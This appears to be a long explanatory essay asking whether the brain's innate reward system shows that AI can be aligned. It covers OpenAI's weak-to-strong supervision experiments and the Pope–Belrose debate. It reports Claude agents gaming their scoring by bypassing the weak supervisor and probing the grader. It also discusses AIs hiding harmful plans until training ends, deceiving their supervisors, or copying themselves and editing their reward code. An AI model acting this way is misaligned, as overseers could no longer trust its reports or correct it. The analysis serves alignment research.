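In 2020, Byrnes gave a milder example of how people manage their future wants. When he tries a new food and loves it, he gains a new goal and is glad to have it. But if he thought reading nihilistic philosophers might make him stop caring about the future, he would be reluctant to read them. A learner that can predict how an experience will change its wants has some choice about which experiences it learns from.

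### People with little concern for others

Everyone in these examples started with ordinary drives. Psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by shallow emotion, lack of remorse and disregard for others, suggests that some people don't. Estimates of how common it is depend on the test. A 2021 review of surveys by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues found an average of 4.5% of adults across all methods, but 1.2% in studies that used the standard checklist, which a trained examiner fills in from an interview and records.

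The condition seems to begin early and depend partly on genes. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues compared 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins, using teachers' ratings of how callous each child was. Genetic differences accounted for about two thirds of the gap between the most callous children and the rest. Few callous seven-year-olds become psychopaths, so this is only indirect evidence about adults.

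It also doesn't show which part of the brain the genes affect. If they act on the steering subsystem, callous people may have unusual innate rewards, from which their cortex has learned normally. In that case the steering worked, but with a different reward function. If the genes act on the learning subsystem, the usual rewards have produced unusual wants, which would be a failure of steering.

The premise says only that nearly everyone ends up with the same basic wants, so it allows for exceptions. But these exceptions involve concern for others, the want that matters most to people who hope to copy the brain's method in AI. It appears to be less dependable than hunger or the avoidance of pain, and even people who have plenty of it differ greatly over whom it should cover.

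### How closely values follow drives

Millidge, who called human values an existence proof, thinks that a loose connection between drives and values is normal. In his 2023 account, the cortex first learns what words like "fair" and "loyal" mean as a language model does, by predicting what people will say and do. At that stage a child can tell what others will call good without caring about it. Praise, blame and frequent association with other things the child likes then attach reward to these concepts.

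Millidge argues that the strongest innate rewards are rare for people who have enough food, warmth and safety, which leaves much of their behaviour undetermined. These people fall back on what their culture has taught them they should do. The cortex can also influence the rewards that later train it.

Millidge uses this account to explain why people often can't say what they want from life, and why their values can change dramatically after a conversation or a move to a new country. He suggests that opinions on unrelated political questions come in bundles because people who constantly hear two ideas together transfer their approval of one to the other, and that propaganda works the same way. He calls the theory speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

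Byrnes objected that Millidge's list of innate rewards was too narrow. People who are neither hungry nor cold still want others to think well of them, and Byrnes puts impressing one's friends in the same category as eating when hungry. In an example he borrowed from the writer Scott Alexander, someone sincerely intends to study Swahili but never does. According to Byrnes, the intention brings a feeling of status, but the studying is tedious. The apparent conflict between a learned value and a base instinct could therefore be a conflict between two innate drives.

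Millidge agreed that social status is directly rewarding. But people gain it by living up to whatever those around them admire, so the same drive can lead to very different lives. Byrnes also accepted that a learned value can go beyond what first produced it. He thinks social drives and particular experiences taught him to value integrity, and that he now has some desire to act with integrity even when he is certain nobody will find out.

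Another reader worried that moral language may hijack deeper drives, redirecting a person's compassion towards spreading a doctrine. Millidge thought this was sometimes true but not always bad, because any outside goal has to draw on a motive the person already has.

By the end, the two men disagreed less about how values form than about how much innate drives matter. Both accept that drives supply much of the motivation and that surroundings determine much of what a person values. The drive for status may be nearly universal, yet it can help make one person a monk and another a soldier. An engineer who wanted a particular outcome would also need to control what the person comes to value, and much of that depends on other people rather than on the steering subsystem.

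### What contraception shows

People often cite contraception as the clearest case of a learner escaping its training. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that evolution selected apes for passing on their genes, but that their descendants, once smart enough to understand this, invented condoms instead of trying to spread their genes.

Evolution built the innate reward function, which then helped to shape what each person wants. As far as anyone knows, no circuit in the hypothalamus tracks how many descendants a person has. The steering subsystem rewards sex, closeness and probably the care of infants, which for most of the past were enough to produce children. A couple who use a condom still do what the drives for sex and closeness encourage, and they get those rewards without having the children that evolution selected for. The gap is therefore between evolution and the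 drives it built, not between those drives and the cortex. The example would be evidence against the third premise only if people had a strong innate drive to have children as such and regularly acted against it.

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) disputes even the gap between what evolution selects for and what the drives reward. Cannell argued that the only fair measure is the success of the species, and that humans have multiplied enormously since they became intelligent. If clever brains usually escaped evolution's control, he wrote, we should find the ruins of other intelligent species that stopped reproducing, and we find none. He added that people have used some form of contraception for at least 5,000 years without the population collapsing.

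One critic replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if they make the species' whole population smaller. By that standard people do badly, because many knowingly have fewer children than they could.

Byrnes instead objected that past success can't show that humans will keep serving evolution's "goal", because it doesn't determine what the goal was. The history of the human species fits many descriptions of what evolution was selecting for, including copies of literal DNA molecules and copies of the same information in any form. Humans have succeeded so far under all of these descriptions. But if people one day replaced their bodies with computer simulations, that would be a total failure under the first description and might be a triumph under the second. Byrnes also notes that human desires could have matched what evolution selected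 for much more closely than they do. For example, men who wanted above all to spread their genes would pay their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

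## OpenAI's experiments with weak supervisors and strong models

The fourth premise of the hopeful argument is that the steering subsystem's relation to the cortex resembles people's relation to a more capable AI. Researchers can't easily test how well people supervise an AI whose work they can't judge, because nobody can grade the results. In December 2023, OpenAI avoided this problem by replacing the human supervisors with a weak AI model, whose mistakes researchers could count.

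Developers mostly steer language models by having people rate answers and then training the model to produce the kind they rate highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) points out that this works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably say whether the code was safe or did what the user wanted. In the paper's experiments, a small language model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one for the future AI.

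### Three models and one score

A language model acquires most of its abilities during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it on a much smaller set of examples of a particular task, each labeled with the desired answer.

For each task, the OpenAI team did three things.

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled a new set of examples and got some of them wrong.
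2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, estimates how well the student could have done with perfect supervision.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs if the student scores higher than its supervisor. The team measured it by the performance gap recovered:

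*performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)*

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 12 of the 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so it scores 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. Because the score is a share of the gap, it doesn't show how large the gap is. A student at 60.6%, with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 61%, would also score 0.6.

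The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

### Results for language, chess and human preferences

The students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but by very different amounts.

| Task | What the model had to predict | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
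| 22 language datasets | Yes-or-no answers about ethics, common sense, the mood of a text and other matters | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A bonus for confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Intermediate supervisors |
| ChatGPT preference data | Which of two answers a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the ratings |

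On the language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap. In chess they recovered less, and some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

The preference task matters most for alignment because it produces the kind of reward model that developers use to adjust chatbots. Students also gained least on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that today's methods of training on human feedback would probably work poorly for AI more capable than people.

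The team also tried to improve on plain fine-tuning. In chess, the smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next. With two intermediate models in this chain, the largest students did much better. The chain helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on preferences. Extra training on the text of ChatGPT conversations raised the share of the performance gap recovered on preferences by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

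The largest improvement came from the auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and here it measures how far the student's answer is from a target. In plain fine-tuning the target is the supervisor's label. The confidence loss mixes in the student's own opinion:

*target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1*

Suppose that the supervisor gives a 60% chance of yes, the student leans towards no, and α is 0.75, the highest value that the team used. The target is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15, so training pushes the student towards a firm no. If the student had leaned towards yes, the target would have been 0.9. The team started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so that the supervisor's labels could influence the student before its own predictions carried much weight.

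With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. In the conference version of the study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) explain that their rounding rule made half of the student's answers count as yes. The rule relies on the datasets having equal numbers of each answer and is practical only when there are few possible answers.

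EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiment with openly available models. Its student outperformed the supervisor on all 21 datasets where the scores left room for improvement. The confidence loss beat the plain one on 16 of the 21, but the average difference could be due to chance (P = 0.135). OpenAI had also found that the confidence loss helped little in models of this size. EleutherAI also had students relabel their own training examples and trained new copies on those labels, but this didn't consistently help.

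### Why a student can beat its teacher

The main explanation is that the student has already learned most of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code has probably acquired, during pretraining, some representation of whether code does what a user asked. The labels then only need to indicate which of the student's concepts the task requires.

Suppose a small model labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable but mislabels sarcastic ones, and a large model is trained on those labels. The large model probably already has a concept of whether a reviewer liked a film, but not of how the small model would label the review. The first concept fits most of the labels and is easier to find, so the large model tends to adopt it and label the sarcastic reviews correctly.

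This account predicts that students will have trouble copying a supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with those errors less than smaller ones did. The researchers had expected the reverse, since a larger model has more capacity to copy anything.

The students still copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall before the student had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. A supervisor's consistent errors are the most dangerous, as they were for the imaginary chick that learned to treat polecats as its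 mother.

Training on flawed labels can also make the right concept easier to find in a model's internal activity, an improvement that doesn't show in its answers. In the 2024 version, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a very simple program to read answers from the student's internal activity. The program was right 72% of the time before the student's fine-tuning and 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels.

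If a strong student outperforms its weak supervisor mainly because of what it already knows, a student without that knowledge should not outperform it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with copies of two open models saved during pretraining, 154 copies of one and 317 of the other. They trained a simple output layer for each copy on a weaker model's judgements of which answers were more helpful or harmless, and left the rest of the copy unchanged. Roughly the first 15 copies of one model did no better than their supervisor. Later copies did better, and then the improvement levelled off. The more easily a simple program could read the relevant concept from a copy's internal activity, the more that copy tended to gain.

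The team also proved, for a simplified network, that a student starting from random settings can fail to learn a hard concept even from correct labels. A student that starts close enough to the right concept improves until the supervisor's consistent errors prevent further progress. Other theorists have found special cases in which a student can outperform its teacher without pretraining, so the proof doesn't cover every kind of learner.

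### When disagreement measures improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how much a student should gain. Their central quantity is the misfit, the difference that remains between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels after training. They proved that

*student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit*

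where each term is an average squared difference. The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it.

For example, two essays each deserve a mark of 5, but the supervisor gives one an 8 and the other a 4. The student represents the essays as equally good, so it has to give both the same mark. The mark that best fits the supervisor's two marks is their average, 6.

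| | First essay | Second essay | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Supervisor | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Student | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The student's marks each differ from the supervisor's by 2, so the misfit is 4, and the student's error is 5 − 4 = 1. The student did not reproduce the supervisor's inconsistency between the essays, but it did copy the supervisor's general tendency to mark too high. A more flexible student could have matched the supervisor's marks of 8 and 4, and its misfit and gain would then both have been zero.

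The proof assumes that the task is to predict a number, scored by squared error, and that the student finds the best possible fit to unlimited labels. It also assumes that the functions the student can learn include the correct answer and form a convex set, meaning that the student can also learn any weighted average of two functions it can learn. The set is convex if developers train only the last layer of a network, but not generally if they train all of it. Charikar and colleagues showed that the result still holds, with extra error terms, if the student can only come close to the truth and sees a limited number of labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to sorting things into categories.

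The last assumption matters most for oversight. If the supervisor's scores of 8 and 4 were correct, the student would still give both essays a 6. The misfit would again be 4, but now it would measure how much worse the student was than the supervisor. A supervisor who sees only the disagreement can't tell whether the student is better or worse.

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 online essay with the same title as OpenAI's paper, compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader expects grammatical sentences, so they learn the subject without the typos. But the theory also suggests that a strong enough student with enough examples should eventually learn to predict the typos too, much as schoolchildren learn to guess the answer a teacher wants. The essay proposes capping the total influence of the weak labels, however many there are.

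OpenAI's larger students showed no sign of reaching this limit, since they copied fewer errors than the smaller ones. But they trained on limited data, and their pretraining had given them little practice at imitating small models. As the essay points out, a student whose pretraining text included a lot of the supervisor's own writing might find imitation much easier.

### Unfamiliar data and weak critics

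A later study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), found that plain weak-to-strong training fails when the examples a model meets differ systematically from those it learned from. Under such distribution shifts, the student often performs worse than its supervisors. The study's proposed method, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. On unfamiliar examples it outperformed the alternatives by more than 30%. It gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors, but it still needs at least one that is accurate enough to rely on.

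A weak model may be more useful as a critic than as a source of answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. On competition math problems, this raised the strong model's score from 71.7% to 75%, although the critic alone could solve only 40% of the problems. On a test of following detailed instructions, the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with a different pair of models.

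Part of the improvement on instructions probably came from the chance to try again. When the researchers allowed 16 attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, the strong model scored 77.8% alone and 90.8% with criticism. It still scored 88% when they reused, where available, criticism that had led it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. But on hard science questions, misleading criticism removed the whole benefit.

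Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as it would have after reading the criticism. Each round used new comments on the model's latest answers. Its average score on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. Its science score rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end. The method keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct, so someone has to know the correct answers. The training results are therefore much weaker evidence about tasks that no supervisor can mark.

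### AI agents working on the problem

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic used AI agents to search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6, which worked in separate workspaces and shared a forum. The agents had to find better ways to train a student model on labels from a supervisor one eighth its size. The student's main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had gained least.

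Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and reached a performance gap recovered of at most 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, and their work cost about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that gave consistent answers when the two options swapped places. It then gave more weight to the supervisor's labels that agreed with that pattern. Like the confidence loss, this method made more use of what the student had already learned.

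The best method carried over fairly well to new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

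The agents also hacked their rewards. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and stopped using the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed one prediction at a time and used the change in their score to work out the correct answer. Anthropic disqualified the entries where it detected these tricks, but Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of them, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to close the loopholes.

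Even the honest entries relied on more than weak supervision. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to a program that scored them against correct answers. The student learned from weak labels, but the correct answers determined which training method won. So 0.97 is a poor estimate of what developers could achieve on a task nobody can mark. The results on mathematics and code are more informative because the agents had developed the methods on a different task, although the researchers adjusted some settings for the new ones.

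*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on a later project in which Claude agents found ways to reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception and flattery, and their best methods could beat the ideas of 28 human researchers.

### Differences from supervising superhuman AI

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons their results might be too optimistic. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A model trained on human labels could then learn to give the answer a person would give, mistakes included, even if it could work out a better one. The strong models in OpenAI's experiments were not already good at predicting what small models would answer, so copying their supervisors was harder.

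The team called the other problem pretraining leakage. The students were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included questions much like those in the tests, with good answers. A superhuman model's best abilities might not appear anywhere in its training text, so weak labels might not bring them out as easily.

The 2024 version includes a partial check on this second worry. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, to supervise stronger models trained on unlabeled pictures. The stronger models recovered 40% to 60% of the gap. Leakage therefore can't explain the whole effect, but sorting pictures is still a task that people do well.

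The experiments also did not use the reward models to train another AI. The OpenAI team measured how accurately students predicted preferences, but left open whether an AI trained to maximize a student's scores could exploit the student's remaining errors.

### Comparing the two training set-ups

In both OpenAI's experiments and the brain, a less capable system helps train a more capable one, but the training works very differently.

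| | OpenAI's experiments | The brain |
|---|---|---|
| When supervision happens | A fixed set of labels, which the student goes through between one and five times | Throughout life, in response to events and to what the animal does |
| What the signal contains | The answer that the supervisor would give | Mostly how good or bad something is |
| How to measure success | Comparison with a copy trained on correct labels | No such copy exists |
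| What the learner already knows | Most of what it needs for the task | Little at birth, and it learns from its senses while the signals arrive |

A fixed set of labels can't respond when the student adopts a mistaken concept. The steering subsystem reacts to what the animal does, and it can revalue a learned prediction when the body's needs change, as it seems to have done in the salt-deprived rats. This gives it more opportunities to correct the learner but also more to mislead it, since a signal that goes wrong late in life can still create new wants. The critics in Jin and colleagues' training are more like the steering subsystem than fixed labels are, because they comment on the student's latest answers.

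A more important difference is that rewards demand less skill from the supervisor than labels do. A supervisor has to attempt the task itself to label an example, as the chick's innate detector does in imprinting, but it only has to recognise a good result to reward one.

Labels and rewards also fail in different ways. A student that imitated its labels perfectly would only match its supervisor, a performance gap recovered of zero, but a learner that became perfect at obtaining reward would exploit every flaw in the signal and could do far worse than an untrained one. Olds's rats came close to this. High scores in OpenAI's experiments are evidence that a student can avoid copying errors, but not that it would avoid exploiting a faulty reward.

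Nobody can calculate the performance gap recovered for a person. The ceiling would be the performance of a second copy of the same cortex, raised on perfect rewards, and people would first have to agree on what makes rewards perfect, for example whether they best spread a person's genes or produce the kindest adult. Most people turn out reasonably well, but without a ceiling, that observation can't be turned into a score between 0 and 1. People overseeing a superhuman AI would also lack a ceiling, so in this respect the brain resembles the real problem more closely than the experiments do.

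The cortex also starts with less knowledge than a pretrained model, since an infant receives rewards long before it has any concept of a friend or a reputation. In the experiments by Yao, Wang and colleagues, weak supervision achieved little at the equivalent stage, when the student had barely begun to learn. Unlike a file of labels, the steering subsystem continues to send signals while concepts form, and it influences which concepts form by directing the senses, for instance when it turns a newborn's gaze towards a face. To copy this, developers would have to steer a model during pretraining, which none of these experiments attempted.

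Fine-tuning makes a language model act on some of what it learned about right and wrong from its pretraining text. If Millidge is right that children also learn moral concepts from other people before they care about those concepts, the brain relies on the same help from human culture that may have made OpenAI's results look too good.

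## The dispute over whether the brain's example carries over to AI

In late 2023, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and used the brain's reward system as part of their case. Critics replied within days, Belrose answered some of them, and the debate continued in online comments for more than a year. Much of the debate concerns the hopeful argument's fourth premise, that the steering subsystem's relation to the cortex resembles people's relation to a more capable AI.

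### The case for optimism

Belrose had set out a five-step argument about the brain earlier that year, in an essay against a pause in AI research.

1. Almost every animal with a brain has an innate reward system, which changes the brain's circuits directly as the animal learns.
2. In people, this system reliably produces certain motives, including empathy for friends, parental feeling and a desire for revenge.
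3. The reward signals that do this are easy to trick and simple enough for the genome to encode.
4. Similarly simple rewards could therefore give dependable motives to an AI of human-level ability.
5. Developers have finer tools than the genome had, so they may already be ahead of it.

Belrose summed up the comparison in a sentence that critics later picked out: "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system."

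Belrose imagined an anthropologist studying humans 100,000 years ago. The anthropologist would have noticed empathy, parental care and revenge, and might have predicted correctly that these would survive changes in culture. The argument doesn't claim that people want what evolution selected for, and the anthropologist would not have concluded that they wanted as many babies as possible. Belrose expects an AI's values to be just as easy to predict, and to match the ones it seems to have while its developers watch it train.

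One of the finer tools developers have is a larger reward function. Belrose pointed out that their reward models are too sophisticated to fit in the human genome. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, about 18 times what the genome can hold.

The other tool is direct access to the AI's internals. Pope and Belrose called the brain a "black box", because nobody can measure or adjust most of its connections, and an AI a "white box", because its developers can read and change every number in it. Parents can only influence a child from the outside, through examples, rewards and punishments, while developers use gradient descent, which calculates how much each number in the network affected an error and changes it in proportion.

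For example, a tiny network might multiply three inputs by three weights and add the results to get 7, when its developer wants 10. The error is 3, and each weight changes by a tenth of that error times its input.

| Input | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 × 3 × 1 = 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 5 |

The network now gives 3 × 2.9 + 1 × 1.3 + 0 × 5 = 10. A neuron could also make this correction by combining a broadcast error with its own recent activity. Gradient descent has an advantage in networks with many layers, where a weight's effect depends on every later weight. It can compute those effects for billions of weights at once, and nobody knows how a brain could do so from a broadcast reward.

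Developers can therefore deliver a training signal much more precisely than the steering subsystem can, but this precision doesn't help them choose the right signal. If the right answer had been 4 and the developer had asked for 10 by mistake, the network would have learned to give 10 just as exactly.

Pope and Belrose also argued that gradient descent would remove a secret plan to kill people, because it could reuse the circuits behind the plan for something that improved the AI's score. This is a good argument against a plan that takes up capacity without improving the score. It is weaker if the circuits never become active during training, since gradient descent would then leave them unchanged, as it did the third weight. It also fails if the plan includes behaving well until training is over, because such a plan helps the AI score well.

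*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objected that there is a "huge gap" between having an AI's weights and understanding what goes on inside it, and that research on AI's inner workings is slow. Pope answered that the argument had almost nothing to do with understanding, because gradient descent gives better control than outside rewards and punishments even to someone who doesn't know how the network works. That is true if the aim is to produce a particular answer. But when two different motives would lead to the same answers, a developer can tell them apart only by looking inside the network, which requires understanding it.

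### Byrnes's objections and Belrose's answers

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes argued that the simplicity of human drives is not reassuring while nobody knows what they are. Commenting on the reply, the writer Kaj Sotala suggested that simplicity might still help, because developers who can experiment on an AI and inspect its internals should need less theory and less trial and error to reproduce simple drives.

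Whether Sotala is right depends on the feedback from each attempt. A six-digit code is simple, but guessing one can take a million tries. If the lock clicks at each correct digit, 60 tries are enough. Developers trying to give an AI compassion would need a similar sign that one attempt had come closer than another, but an AI that merely acts compassionate could give the same sign.

Byrnes also rejected the comparison between human feedback and innate drives. Developers train a reward model on adults' ratings, so it learns what adults prefer. Innate drives differ from adult preferences, as a sense of humour differs from the circuit that Byrnes believes triggers laughter, from which it develops over many years. Byrnes said he might agree that a reward model captures the sense of humour well, but the simplicity of the innate drive is no evidence of whether it does.

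Pope and Belrose were struck by how well people turn out, given that parents have only crude tools. Byrnes thinks this gives parents too much credit, and that people become reasonably kind mostly because of innate drives to fit in, help others and imitate those they admire. He found the idea that parents shape children into kind adults almost as absurd as the idea that they shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. On this view, people turn out well mainly because of the steering subsystem, not their parents. AI developers would then have to do evolution's job of designing the drives, which is harder than a parent's job.

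Byrnes's broadest complaint was that the essay's evidence came from language models, whereas he expects the most powerful future AI to work more like a brain and learn continually. Pope and Belrose had said that developers could test an AI many times and reset its memory after each test. Byrnes replied that once a brain-like AI did anything, even read the morning newspaper, it would no longer be quite the system they had tested. Controlling what it sees wouldn't give developers full control either, since a person can work out something important just by lying in bed and thinking.

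Belrose flatly denied that the case depended on language models. Developers could let the AI keep learning in different environments during testing. Continual learning is known to be unstable, but the instability harms an AI's abilities as well as its motives, so Belrose wanted a specific reason to think that the motives would suffer more, and in ways that testing would miss. Belrose added that acting as the AI's innate reward system just means changing its circuits directly, which developers could also do with a brain-like AI.

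Sotala thought Byrnes had overstated the newspaper problem. He argued that someone who had spent a year observing a person's every thought would still understand that person after breakfast. Byrnes accepted this, but said the better comparison was with how a person's values change over years. He expects future AIs to resemble company founders, who must keep learning unfamiliar things, in combinations that no standard test could cover.

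Byrnes and Belrose also disagreed about secret desires. A person can have one for years, never act on it and think millions of other thoughts without the brain erasing it. Byrnes took this as a sign that the argument about secret plans doesn't apply to brains, probably because reward prediction errors change desires more crudely than gradient descent would. Belrose asked why anyone would expect the reward system to erase every secret desire, and how anyone knew it wasn't erasing some. Those are fair questions about the brain, but they don't help an engineer who needs to remove a secret desire from an AI that learns desires the way the brain does.

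Finally, Byrnes argued that pretraining makes a language model produce whatever text it expects, whereas people imitate others because they want to. Belrose saw no reason why this difference should matter for safety, but it affects what we can infer from good behaviour. Byrnes argued as recently as July 2026 that language models still get most of their power from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. If he is right, a chatbot's politeness is mainly evidence that a program can imitate polite people, and weaker evidence that rewards can produce a wish to be polite.

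### AlphaZero with its reward reversed

A commenter called Noosphere89 defended the optimists with a different argument. If human drives are simple, the commenter argued, people must learn most of their values during life, and many other simple reward functions would probably work about as well as the human one.

Byrnes answered with the chess program AlphaZero, whose reward function is little more than +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After training, its evaluation of chess positions contains millions of bits of detail, nearly all of it learned. But if the programmers swapped the +1 and the −1 and trained the same program in the same way, it would become excellent at losing. The reward function, which is not learned, therefore determines what AlphaZero learns to aim for. Byrnes asked Noosphere89 to write down the reward function that a brain-like AI should have.

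Noosphere89 thought that reversing the reward was an unrepresentative example and that brains tolerate smaller changes well. This is reasonable, because a reversal is the largest change anyone could make, so it shows that the reward matters but not how exact it has to be. Nobody has measured how far the human reward function could differ from its usual form and still produce a decent person.

Noosphere89 at first declined to write a reward function and left the task to others, because the argument depended only on a simple one existing. Noosphere89 later proposed learning it from examples. Developers would write large amounts of text in which an AI behaves well even when people behave badly. They would also add situations that lead a badly motivated AI to reveal itself, early enough in training that it couldn't yet deceive anyone. To support the proposal, Noosphere89 borrowed Beren Millidge's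 argument that judging is easier than doing. Small children, for example, know what they want long before they can get it.

Byrnes objected that a reward function of this kind scores an AI's actions without access to its motives. If developers reward an AI for confessing to bad intentions, it will learn to confess whether or not it has any. If they demand proof, it may keep misbehaving so that it has something to report, while doing other things in secret.

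Current AI models provide some evidence, since developers train them partly with rewards. Anthropic can read and change every weight in its models, but the Claude agents that searched for better weak-to-strong methods still exploited their scoring in ways the researchers hadn't foreseen. Such access therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself. It is also hard to tell why a model doesn't cheat. It might have the goal of doing the task properly, or it might have recognised a test or learned which tricks get caught.

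### When the learner outgrows its supervisor

In 2020 a reader of one of Byrnes's early posts on the brain raised a problem that better training tools don't solve. If the cortex became much stronger while the structures beneath it stayed the same, the cortex could probably find a way to deceive or bypass them, either to get more reward or to stop them from changing it. Byrnes agreed, writing that without careful effort the learner would eventually be clever enough to undermine its supervisor and would then keep whatever values it had at that moment.

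He saw two reasons for hope. One was that an AI's supervisor doesn't have to be as simple as a brainstem. Less powerful AIs could steer more powerful ones using tools for inspecting the learner's internals, and these supervisors could run faster and in many copies. The other was that developers might give the learner a motive not to undermine its supervisor.

Byrnes wasn't confident that either would work. The second depended on the idea that an AI willing to accept correction would help correct any remaining faults in its own motives. In a dialogue he wrote with himself in 2026, his pessimistic side dismisses this idea as wishful thinking, and he concludes that aiming for such an AI is worse and harder than his preferred plan.

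The first hope differs from the brain's example, because the cortex has no series of ever-smarter supervisors. Pope and Belrose relied on a similar idea when they argued that each generation of controllable AI could help people control the next. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought this would work if each generation could make sure the next one really shared its aims. It might not work if each generation could only prevent the next from doing serious damage while using its labour. In that case, every AI smarter than people might secretly have other aims and wait to act on them until its tasks became too hard for people to check.

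Even the stronger condition has to hold many times in a row. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving the original aims, and nobody can repair a failure, ten handovers have a 60% chance of all succeeding and twenty have a 36% chance. At 99% per handover, the chance for ten is 90%. OpenAI's experiments with chains of supervisors are not encouraging, since intermediate models helped with chess but not with predicting human preferences.

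### Six differences between the brain and a supervised AI

Evolution developed the steering subsystem through an enormous number of failures. An animal whose innate rewards led it towards predators left few descendants, but its failure did little wider damage. Developers can also learn from failure, and more efficiently because they can repeat an experiment exactly, as long as each failure leaves people able to try again. Belrose accepts this condition, and thinks that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in ability, which would leave no time for correction. But Belrose considers such jumps unlikely and expects each system to be only modestly more powerful than the last. If progress is faster than that, the brain's example is less reassuring.

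All those trials also took place under particular conditions. Seth Herd, another commenter, pointed out that human social drives evolved to work in a normal human life, and doubted that the same mechanisms would give an AI good motives under very different training. The chicks that imprint on a rotating box are a small example of what can happen when the surroundings change.

A second difference is that the cortex can't leave the subcortical structures that supervise it. They share a skull and a blood supply, and a cortex that destroyed its own brainstem would die within minutes. They also carry the same genes, so natural selection wouldn't favour a cortex that disabled the structures beneath it. People can adjust their drives with appetite drugs, but developing those drugs took many people decades. An AI is a computer program, so with the right access it could copy itself to another machine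 or edit the code that calculates its reward, and its survival wouldn't depend on that of its overseers.

Human ability is also limited. Another critic of Belrose said that no one in history could suddenly start designing nanotechnology in their head, or treat other people as machines with known faults. Belrose replied that the objection assumed an absurdly sudden leap in AI's abilities. But even gradual progress could take AI far outside the range in which the brain's method has worked. The human cortex outgrew the chimpanzee's over millions of years, so the steering subsystem had a long time to adapt. Within a few years, developers have enormously increased the computation they use to train AI models. Computation and brain size are different measures, but no animal lineage has had innate drives steering a learner that grew so quickly.

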